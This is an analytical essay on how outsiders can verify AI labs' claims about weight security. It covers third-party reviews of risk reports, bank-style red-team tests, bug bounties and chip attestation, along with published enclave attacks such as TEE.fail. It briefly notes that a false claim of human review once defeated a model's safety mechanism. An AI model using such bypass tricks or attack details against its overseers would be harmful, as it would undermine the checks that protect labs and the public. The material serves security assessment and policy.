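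Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust can also request a review. Anthropic selects the candidates and consults its board. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewer gets the whole report, except anything Anthropic can't legally share, and has 30 days to comment. The published review must cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions are reasonable. The reviewer may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

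These rules are good once they apply, but the first condition depends on a model's skill at research, so a report could redact six caveats about weight security, as the August one did, without triggering a review. Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and outsiders may dispute its judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

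METR had also reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, and its review shows that an outside reader can find weaknesses in a lab's evidence. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was nowhere near able to automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "less than 50 per cent", which might mean anything from 0 to 49. Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic summarised the results as though all 16 had said no.

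METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A SOC 2 auditor has no standard way to say that a conclusion is right but the argument for it is bad, and readers need to know both.

METR reviewed whether a model could automate research, so its agreement with the conclusion is no evidence about whether anyone could steal the model's weights. A similar review of a security claim would need people who know how to break into data centres.

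### Who decides what the auditor may publish

METR has worked under several sets of terms at Anthropic in 2026, and they had different effects on what the public could read.

| Subject of METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (review dated April) | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Could block the review or redact it | Nothing |
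| Misaligned AI, August report (October) | The internal version of the report only | Could block the review or redact it | Nothing |
| How far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research (November) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A lab's power to block publication casts doubt on a review even if the lab never uses it, because readers can't know whether other reviews were blocked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had this power over their review and that none of their conclusions changed during the process. That disclosure helps, but readers still can't tell whether the reviewers wrote more gently from the start because Anthropic could block the review.

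In October Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto the findings under the new arrangement. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

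The study with the deepest access was also, unsurprisingly, the most heavily redacted, since evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handles this problem about as well as it could. It includes a table listing the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still can't check the reasoning.

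Parliament cannot either. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to give the committee the missing information. In the company's letter of reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

An audit of weight security would have to keep even more secret. Anthropic made its redactions to avoid helping competitors, and commercial secrets lose value with time, but the most informative evidence in a security audit would be a list of ways to steal the weights. The public could see little more than the auditor's conclusion, the scope of the audit, and how confident the auditor is. Those are worth having only if the auditor was free to publish an unfavorable conclusion.

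### What to ask of any audit report

A reader with the full report can answer most of these questions in an hour. Someone who has only the public summary can ask the lab.

| Question | Where to look | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the auditor examine the machines that hold the weights, including those used for training? | The system description, or the scope line on an ISO certificate | Only a customer product appears there |
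| Which attacker did the auditor have in mind? | The commitments or objectives that the auditor tested against | None, or "unauthorised parties" |
| Whose controls did the auditor leave out? | The list of suppliers and the carve-outs | The cloud host is missing, and the lab can't supply the host's own report |
| What did the auditor test, as opposed to reading or asking about? | The table of tests | Entries that amount to "we asked management" |
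| Which controls failed? | The exceptions and management's replies | Missing approvals for access to weights, even under a clean opinion |
| What did the lab fix before publication? | The auditor, if willing to answer | No record of the original findings |
| When did the period end, and what has changed since? | The first page, then the lab's own news | A new data centre, covered only by a letter from the lab's management |
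| Who chose and paid the auditor, and could the lab block or edit the report? | The terms of engagement | The lab won't disclose them |

Brundage and colleagues expect labs to fix problems during an audit. This is good for security, but the published conclusion may describe a lab when its security was better than usual. A lab that fixed twenty serious flaws in the month before the report came out isn't in the same position as one that had none, even if both get a clean opinion.

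A reader who can ask the auditor only one question could ask whether they would sign a statement such as "ten professionals with $1 million and six months would probably have failed to copy the weights". An auditor who has done only a SOC 2 examination should refuse, because nothing in that examination supports the claim. If the auditor agrees to sign, the next question is who tried to copy the weights.

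## Testing by attack

In a penetration test, a company hires skilled people to break into its systems and report how far they get. Such a test often covers only one system, while a real thief can choose any route. European financial regulators have spent more than a decade developing a harder kind of test, and an AI lab could copy most of it.

### How regulators organise attacks on banks

Britain's scheme, CBEST, started in 2014. The EU's equivalent is TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming. A "red team" is the group that plays the attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires certain banks to take such a test every three years, and around 80 banking groups have received notice, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026). DORA and its technical standards are binding law (ECB, 2025), while TIBER-EU is a handbook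 for following them.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a test begins with a letter from the authority. The bank then forms a small control team to manage the test in secret, even from the bank's own security staff. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) explains that people who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which would distort the result.

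Next the bank lists its most important functions, the systems that support them, and at least one "flag" for each system, which is something the attackers must achieve, such as reading or changing particular data. The attackers can start from anywhere in the bank's network. In Britain the regulator names the services to test, the firm proposes the systems, and the two agree on the targets, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. A British firm therefore can't simply leave out a service it is worried about.

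An outside intelligence company then studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed machines and revealing posts by employees, and it writes attack scenarios based on groups that might target the bank. The Bank of England wants every assessment to consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier.

The red team has at least 12 weeks to attack the live systems. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working login, and must record that it did. The leg-up stands in for access that real attackers might gain by preparing for months or by breaking laws that testers have to obey.

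Leg-ups also let one test reach several layers of defence. Suppose a red team has a 20 per cent chance of getting into a network in 12 weeks and, once inside, an 80 per cent chance of reaching its target. Without a leg-up, it will fail 84 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), usually without getting inside to find how weak the internal defences are.

Afterwards the red team reports what it did and the defenders report what they noticed. The two groups go through the attack step by step, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses. The authority then signs an attestation that gives the dates, the functions in scope and whether the bank used its own staff as testers.

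Banks don't pass or fail the test. The attestation confirms that the bank ran it properly, so a bank can get one even if the red team captured every flag. If an AI lab announced that it had "completed" a test like this, outsiders would learn almost nothing about its security.

### What testers found at British financial firms

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports that testers used 469 successful "tactics" in 13 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is one stage of an attack, such as gaining a foothold or moving to another machine, so the figure is not a count of break-ins and doesn't show how often the testers reached their final targets.

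Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms hadn't patched their systems or had failed to separate software under development from the live network. Others had badly tuned monitoring that was poor at detecting the early stages of an attack or data leaving the network. A lab trying to stop weight theft would need to detect both.

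The firms had also scored themselves on how well they gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores beat the targets in every area. Those scores measure something narrower than whether an attacker can get in, but they don't give much reason to trust self-assessment.

The regulator can order a test after an incident, so the 13 may not be typical of the sector. Labs are also younger than banks and have less old equipment, though they have grown much faster. Even so, the tested firms matter to the whole financial system and know their regulator may test them. A reader who knows nothing else about a lab should expect a good red team to get far into its systems.

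### A test for model weights

A lab could adapt the banks' procedure as follows.

1. An outside party chooses the team. European banks hire the testers themselves, although the authority checks their qualifications and the largest banks can't use their own staff. A lab that picks its testers faces the same temptation as a company that picks its auditor, so a regulator, an insurer or a large customer should do it. The Bank of England also strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments.

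2. The lab plants a stand-in for the weights. This is a worthless file of the same size and format, on the same kind of machine and behind the same controls. Stealing the real weights would be more realistic, but it would create another copy to protect. The outside party should decide where the file goes, because the lab might otherwise guard it better than the real thing. The team has to get the whole file out, since the size of the weights is part of the defence.

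3. The scope includes suppliers and people. A lab needs its cloud hosts' permission for this, and the ECB recommends that banks write such permission into their contracts. Testers can't bribe or threaten anyone, so a trusted engineer has to play the part of a recruited one, with a real account and a real laptop. CBEST may leave out physical attacks. TIBER-EU lets testers try to get into buildings if the bank consents, and a test for weights should do the same.

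4. The lab and the outside party write down the team's size, budget, time and leg-ups before the test starts. Otherwise nobody can say afterwards which attacker the team represented.

5. The testers send the same report to the lab and the outside party at the same time. Under TIBER-EU the bank's control team gets it first and passes it on.

The fourth step matters because the banks' tests are small compared with the attacks a lab may face. DORA's minimum is a manager and two testers for 12 weeks, or 36 person-weeks if all three work full time. RAND's third category of attacker has ten professionals working for several months. If they work for six months, that is 260 person-weeks, about seven times DORA's minimum. The fourth category, a standard operation by a leading state agency, has 100 specialists working for a year, about 144 times DORA's minimum. Giving the testers a login on the first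 day makes up some of the difference, but a lab that survives the minimum test has shown little about how it would do against a state.

On the fifth step, the British rules are stricter than the European ones. A firm has to remove personal information and technical details, such as system names, before the regulator sees the reports. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says the firm should leave everything else unredacted unless it is required to do otherwise. The regulator can also demand every draft, so it can check whether a serious finding became milder between the first version and the last.

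British testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm they are testing of trying to make the result look better. The Bank of England's examples include leaving vulnerable systems out of scope, tipping off the security staff, altering the final report, and pressing the testers for a good outcome. A lab's contract with its testers could copy that clause almost word for word.

There is a case for telling outsiders less about test results. The Dutch central bank keeps its testing team separate from its supervisors, and the tested institution, not the team, has to share the results with them. In the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Rob Wassink (DNB) on cyber testing*, Wassink says this creates the trust people need to share information. He has a point, since a lab that expects a bad result to hurt it has reason to make the test easy. But the confidentiality that helps a lab learn from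 a test can also make the test weaker evidence for outsiders. A lab could run private tests to find its weaknesses and a separate test to convince outsiders, provided it announces the separate test in advance.

### What a failed attack is worth

Outsiders can use the likelihood ratio to judge how much to conclude from a red team's failure. To calculate it, they need to estimate how often such a team would get into labs with strong security and labs with weak security. The figures here are assumptions, since nobody has tested enough labs to measure these rates.

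If testers running a full test break into 90 per cent of weak labs and 30 per cent of strong ones, a weak lab has a 10 per cent chance of surviving and a strong lab has 70 per cent. A strong lab is therefore seven times as likely to survive as a weak one, a ratio of 70/10.

Now suppose the lab excludes its cloud hosts from the test and forbids the testers to deceive staff. The testers then break into only 40 per cent of weak labs and 20 per cent of strong ones, so the ratio of the strong labs' pass rate to the weak labs' falls to 80/60, or about 1.3. The narrower test is easier for both kinds of lab to pass, but it helps weak labs far more because they had neglected the excluded routes.

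A lab can also weaken the evidence from good tests by choosing which results to publish. If it runs five independent full tests and publishes only the best result, it needs to survive only one. A strong lab with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each test would survive at least one 99.8 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), but a weak lab with a 10 per cent chance would still do so about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The strong lab is then only about 2.4 times as likely as the weak one to have a success to publish, down from 7 times with a single test.

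| What the outsider learns | Chance at a strong lab | Chance at a weak lab | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the lab is strong, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers failed in a full test announced in advance | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| The attackers failed in a narrow test | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| The attackers failed in the best of five full tests | 99.8% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
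| The attackers failed in exactly one of five full tests | 2.8% | 33% | 0.09 | 8% |
| The attackers succeeded in a full test | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 25% |

The third and fourth rows could describe the same lab. An outsider who sees only the best result would lean towards trusting the lab's security, but should be nearly sure it is weak after seeing all five. The lab should therefore register each test with the outside party before the test starts, because an unregistered result may be the best of many.

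A single successful attack is weaker evidence of poor security than most people would expect, because on these figures a good red team succeeds against even strong labs 30 per cent of the time. It still refutes a lab's claim that such a team would probably fail, if the lab committed beforehand to treating a successful attack as a refutation.

These ratios depend on guesses about strong and weak labs, but test results can also give an upper limit on the attackers' true chance of success without such guesses. If ten independent attempts all fail, that limit is 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because attackers with a 26 per cent chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰).

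Bringing the limit down to 5 per cent takes 59 failed attacks in a row. A lab that took one test every three years, as European banks do, would need more than 170 years. The imaginary lab that wanted each attempt to have at most a 0.26 per cent chance of success would need nearly 1,200 failed attacks. Attack tests can expose a weak lab, but they can't establish odds this low. A lab needs an assurance case to do that.

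### The price of a working attack

Outsiders might learn more from a price than from a pass or a fail. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a product's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find a flaw and exploit it. He thought software companies neglected security because customers had no way to compare it, which is the problem Akerlof described.

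In his method, a company uses rewards to establish a minimum cost of breaking its own product. It offers a fixed sum for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than that sum would have done so and collected the reward, so finding one must cost at least that amount. RSA, a security company, had offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its encryption keys.

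To put a ceiling on the cost of breaking a rival's product, the company offers a reward for the first working attack on that product. If someone sells it an attack for $50,000, a criminal could have bought the same attack for the same price. If the floor on the cost of breaking the company's own product is higher than that ceiling, the company has shown that its product is more secure, at least until the rival fixes the flaw. A trusted third party confirms the sale and the price without revealing the details of the attack, because the rival could use them to fix the flaw, and the company would then have paid to improve its rival's product.

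Schechter also suggested starting with a small reward and raising it slowly. People who find a flaw can't hold out for more money, since someone else may report it first. The size of the reward when a flaw is reported then shows roughly how hard the flaw was to find.

An AI lab can establish the floor this way, but a rival can't lawfully establish the ceiling. Schechter was writing about packaged software, which anyone can buy and attack at home, whereas attacking a lab's network without permission is a crime. The lab can establish a floor by running a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, but that floor applies only to the routes the bounty covers. If the rules forbid deceiving staff or entering buildings, the bounty doesn't show how much it would cost to bribe an engineer.

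Even an accurate floor may be too low to matter. Suppose a lab offers $1 million to anyone who can copy its stand-in file. Each attempt costs $300,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The average winnings are $100,000, so no sensible team will try, and the prize will go unclaimed. A thief willing to keep trying would expect to spend $3 million, which is above the floor, as Schechter's theory predicts, but far less than the cost of training a frontier model. To discourage a thief who is after money, the cost to break has to exceed what the weights are worth to the thief.

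A thief may also spread the cost of an attack over several victims. Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* studies thieves who exploit one flaw at many organisations that use the same system. Schechter's earlier paper makes the same point in a footnote: a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but not if the thief can repeat the theft ten times. Labs use commercial software that thousands of other companies also run, so a thief may have recovered the cost of an attack before reaching the lab.

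Bounty prices are least useful as evidence of security against intelligence agencies. An agency that finds a flaw in a lab's defences has no reason to sell it to the lab, and its budget for a top-priority operation may be far larger than any bounty.

A lab that promptly pays large rewards for reported security flaws is at least willing to hear about them. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many people are looking as well as on the quality of the software. Having no reports could mean that the software is good or that the reward is too small to attract anyone. An outsider should ask what the lab pays for the most serious category of flaw, what it excludes, and whether reports have stopped at that price.

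### When the attacker is an AI model

AI is making it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws. By November 2026, Anthropic had used its own models to find thousands of confirmed flaws. But attackers don't need the newest models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that researchers have shown weaker, widely available models finding software flaws about as well as systems that have had far more publicity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in its contribution to the Bank of England's findings that AI has also made it easier to trick staff with false messages.

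AI agents make attack tests cheaper and broader. A human red team spends three months on a few promising routes. AI agents could try every machine that holds weights every night, including forgotten test servers that people would skip, and repeat the tests whenever the lab changes its software.

The number of attempts can mislead, though. If 1,000 independent attempts failed, the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent on the chance of success. But 1,000 runs of the same model are not independent, because a flaw missed in the first run may be missed in all the others. A lab should use several different models, and people as well. Agents also can't walk into a data centre or befriend an engineer, so software may soon be the best-tested route to the weights, while the physical and human routes remain as uncertain as before.

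When tests take little time and money, a lab can also hide bad results more easily. A weak lab that runs 50 full tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of survival, has a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving at least one. If it publishes only that one, the likelihood ratio is almost 1, so the result barely helps outsiders tell it from a strong lab. Registering tests in advance is therefore essential when a lab can run another one overnight, though it was already useful when each test took a team of experts three months.

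Results also go out of date sooner. The ECB describes its tests as "snapshots", and Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusion of an AI system's audit may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". A better hacking model can also make an old attack test result worthless, even if the lab has changed nothing.

The effect can be large. This table shows results for the full test, with a ratio of 7, when the chance that changes make the result irrelevant is 3 per cent or 10 per cent each month. Once a result is irrelevant, the lab's strength today has nothing to do with its strength on the day of the test. Both percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that half of all labs are strong.

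| Age of the result | Ratio if 3% of results expire each month | Ratio if 10% expire each month |
|---|---|---|
| New | 7 | 7 |
| Three months | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| One year | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Three years | 1.7 | 1.0 |

At the slower rate, a test that a bank repeats every three years still has some value when the next one is due. At the faster rate, it loses half its value within three months and nearly all of it within a year or two. Nobody knows which rate is right for a frontier lab, but the faster one is probably closer for a lab that changes its systems weekly while hacking models improve.

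A test report should therefore name the AI models the testers used and the date of the test. The lab could promise a new test whenever a much better hacking model becomes widely available, even if the last test is less than a year old. It should also give the testers its own strongest model, released or not. Otherwise the test would leave out a tool that the lab's employees may already have and outside attackers may have before the claim expires.

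### Do governments test labs' defences?

A lab may point out that government experts have already tested its technology. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld.

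CAISI tests what a model can do that might threaten national security and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. In earlier work with Anthropic, tests showed that a false claim of human review could defeat a safety mechanism, which Anthropic then fixed. Such findings are relevant to misuse, but they are not evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights.

SecureWorld describes no attempt by CAISI to break into a lab's own network. CAISI might do such work in secret, and would have good reasons to. Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute is known for testing models and their safeguards. Outsiders should assume that neither body has tested a lab's defences unless it states what it attacked.

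Cooperation with these bodies is therefore very weak evidence that the weights are secure. Every major American frontier lab now takes part, so outsiders can't use participation to tell a lab with strong security from one with weak security. Cooperation may even give a lab more to protect, because developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, which would be especially useful to a thief. A lab should state whether its security claim covers these versions.

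CAISI could in principle act as the outside party that chooses a lab's red team, and it might draw on the government's knowledge of how foreign agencies operate. But it isn't well placed to do so yet. It has no permanent legal standing, and in 2026 the White House had CAISI's new director removed after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Its agreements with the labs are also voluntary, so a lab that expected to do badly could refuse to let CAISI attack its network, whereas a large European bank has to take the test once it is notified.

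## Technical proof: hardware attestation and measured limits on outgoing data

An attack test needs a skilled team, and its result may be out of date within months. Equipment can supply some evidence every day. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and a remote party checks the signature. A meter on a data centre's network lines can count the data that leaves, and the count puts an upper bound on how fast anyone could have copied the weights over those lines. Each method proves only a narrow claim, and a lab that owns the hardware may be able to fake the result.

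### How remote attestation works

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory, including model weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of the processor that keeps some code and data out of reach, usually by encrypting the memory they use. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, AMD sells SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers something similar for its AI chips.

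Suppose a customer of the imaginary lab wants to know that a server is running the approved program for Model M.

1. The lab publishes a reference value, which is a hash of the approved program.
2. When the server starts the program, the chip computes a hash of the code it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The customer sends the server a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip puts the measurement and the number into a report and signs it with a secret key tied to that chip.
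5. The customer uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that a genuine chip signed the report, checks the number, and compares the measurement with the reference value.

The random number prevents the server from reusing a report made before someone changed the software. Changing even one character of the program would change the measurement. But the measurement covers only what the chip loaded at startup, so files that the server opens later need a separate running log, which the hardware must also protect from tampering.

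Outsiders learn little from a match if only the lab knows what the program does. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that the customer then learns only that "something with this digest is running". One remedy is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then read the program and compute the reference value themselves.

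A lab could still send one customer a special version of the program along with its matching hash. A public log that the lab can add to but not delete from makes this much riskier. If customers accept only programs in the log, the lab has to put the special version where everyone can see it.

Apple uses this approach in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect, and a phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post on security engineering, emphasises that the user's device, not Apple, decides whether to accept a server. The messaging app Signal did something similar in 2017, when it used Intel's SGX to find which of a user's contacts were on Signal while keeping the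 contact list private.

A lab could protect its weights with the same mechanism that Apple's system uses to protect users' data from Apple. It would encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to machines that attest to running approved software. A thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't use it, and an engineer couldn't load the weights into a program written to export them.

All of this covers only the machines that attest. Each report proves what is running on one machine, so no number of reports can show that there isn't another copy of the weights elsewhere. If 10,000 servers produce valid reports every hour but somebody has left an unencrypted copy on an old test machine, the weights are easy to steal even though every report is true. An outsider still depends on an auditor to search for copies missing from the lab's list.

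The approved program may also contain mistakes. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, stresses that attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is correct. A flaw that lets users read the server's memory would be present on every machine that passes the check.

### Proving that a model is the one auditors tested

A lab could train its model on an auditor's test questions if the auditor shares them, but giving the auditor the model's weights instead creates another copy to protect. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by having the lab and the auditor encrypt their material and send it to an enclave that neither can look inside.

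The lab can first use an enclave to make a smaller version of the model, with a signed report that links the smaller version's hash to the full model's. During the audit, the enclave runs the tests and posts the result to a public log, with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later sends a question to an enclave running the same model, the answer comes with a signed report that links it to those weights and to the logged result.

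Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and compressed it to 4 bits per weight so it would fit. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The table gives the speed and cost in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

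| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave more than doubled the cost of using the same four cores, because it needed a larger machine. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without an enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics chips that support enclaves to cost as little as five times as much.

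A lab could afford this for an occasional audit. At the prototype's prices, a million-token test would cost $58 instead of $1.20, though it would take more than six days. Answering every customer this way would be far too slow. A frontier model also needs many AI chips working together, which the prototype didn't cover.

The design can support a claim that nobody has secretly changed the weights since the audit. A customer who gets a signed report with each answer can check that the weights still have the hash that the auditor tested. A backdoor added before the audit could remain, unless the tests happened to trigger it. The design is not evidence that nobody has stolen the weights, but it removes one way they could leak, because the auditor never holds a copy.

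Customers also have to trust the company that makes the enclave. Amazon makes Nitro, and it may also be the host whose staff the lab is guarding against. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. Faking the result would then require defeating every system that readers trust. But each system would hold a copy of the weights, so a thief could steal them by breaking into any one.

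### Proving something about secret code

A lab may not want to publish the source code of the program that handles its weights, but without it outsiders can't compile the program and compute the reference value. Imamura proposes using two enclaves to attest to a property of the code instead.

The first enclave is a builder, an idea from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. It compiles the lab's secret source code and signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program. The second enclave, an auditor, runs automated checks on the same source and signs a statement linking that source hash to the results.

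A customer then attests the lab's server in the usual way and gets the hash of the running program. The builder's statement links that hash to the hash of its source code, and the auditor's statement links the source hash to the test results. The customer learns that the running program came from code that passed the checks, without seeing the code. Only the builder's and auditor's own programs have to be open to inspection.

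The imaginary lab could use this to support the claim that its server software gives the weights no route to an outside connection. One suitable check is taint analysis, which traces where data can go inside a program. The lab could also give the auditor enclave a formal proof to check in private, though the proof would hold only if its assumptions about the hardware were correct.

Imamura's prototype does much less than this. It checks a short program for syntax errors, scans it for common security mistakes with a free tool called Bandit, and signs the result inside an Intel SGX enclave. It doesn't include the builder or the customer's side of the process. The scheme is plausible, but nobody has shown it working on software as complicated as a frontier lab's.

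A lab could also run many checks and show only the ones it passed. To prevent this, Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance which checks they require, much as a lab should register attack tests before running them. Customers should also ask about code libraries that the program loads after it starts, because someone can change those without changing the program the enclave checked.

### Three attacks on the chips in 2025

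In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs. All three need only cheap equipment and use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

In current server chips, the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same result until the key changes. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out a secret, as WireTap and TEE.fail do. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses point to the same memory, which lets the attacker read and change protected data.

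| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4, the older type | Under $1,000 | Intel's SGX, including the keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Memory that SGX protects, which can also expose those keys |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Signing keys for SGX and TDX, secrets inside AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation |

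The attackers need to open the machine. For TEE.fail, they also need to control its operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier's post, and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on this hardware. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *TEE.fail*) carried out the attack with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

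Stealing one signing key does far more damage than breaking one machine. Chuang and colleagues took a key from a fully updated Intel chip and could then sign reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. The Nvidia attack matters most for AI labs, because their model weights are on AI chips when in use.

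The manufacturers don't plan to fix the problem. In response to the first two attacks, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption had never covered attackers with this kind of access, as it had stated in 2021. It added that a setting on some newer chips gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing chips encrypt memory, so the weakness will probably last as long as the chips do.

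This position is reasonable for the product's original purpose. Companies buy TEEs mainly to protect their data from other people's software on a rented server, and according to the AMD introduction, customers have to trust the host not to attack the hardware physically. That is a problem when someone uses the same chips to check up on the host, because the check then depends on trusting the party being checked.

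### When the lab owns the hardware

A lab that attests to its own security has everything these attacks require. The machines are in its buildings or its cloud host's, its engineers control the operating systems, and nobody will interrupt them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) warns that a dishonest operator can produce a valid attestation while running the workload on hardware it physically controls.

A report from a lab's own machine is therefore closer to a statement by the lab than to independent proof. It is still better evidence than an ordinary statement because it is harder to fake. One person can write a false sentence in a safety framework, but several engineers would have to commit fraud and keep it secret to forge attestations.

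How much an attestation report should count depends on how many labs would forge one. Suppose every lab that runs the approved software can produce a valid report. If 5 per cent of the other labs would forge one, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a reader who was 50 per cent confident that a lab runs the approved software should become 95 per cent confident. If half of them would, the ratio is 2 and the reader's confidence should rise only to 67 per cent. A company that fears prosecution and has staff who are likely to leak is probably nearer the first case, while a government cheating on an arms-control treaty is nearer the second.

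The attacks also weaken a lab's defence against its cloud host. TEEs can stop host staff who attack through software, but a technician who can open the server and control its operating system may be able to extract a key or read protected data. Guards and cameras make this hard to do secretly, but they help much less if the host's managers ordered the theft, which is the scenario Habryka raised in criticising Anthropic.

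One partial answer is to show where a chip is. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai describes a scheme in which an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each chip it owns. The customer checks that the number in the attestation report matches a certificate. This check adds about five milliseconds. A forger using a key stolen from a chip in a basement would fail, because nobody has certified that chip. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors.

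How much the certificate proves depends on who signs it. If the lab certifies its own machines, outsiders learn that the lab physically controls them, which was already their concern. A certificate from a cloud company gives some protection against a dishonest lab, but none against a dishonest cloud company. Sakurai's scheme explicitly does not cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by having several independent members witness machines in person and vote on each addition to a shared register. This is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't require outsiders to trust any single company.

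Cloud companies differ in what they certify. The Ritual engineer found that an attestation from one of Google's protected virtual machines contained no signature from Google, so anyone could run Google's published start-up software at home and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft's attestation does show that a machine is in Microsoft's cloud, but the hardware's measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer, and customers can't confirm that this layer matches the published source code.

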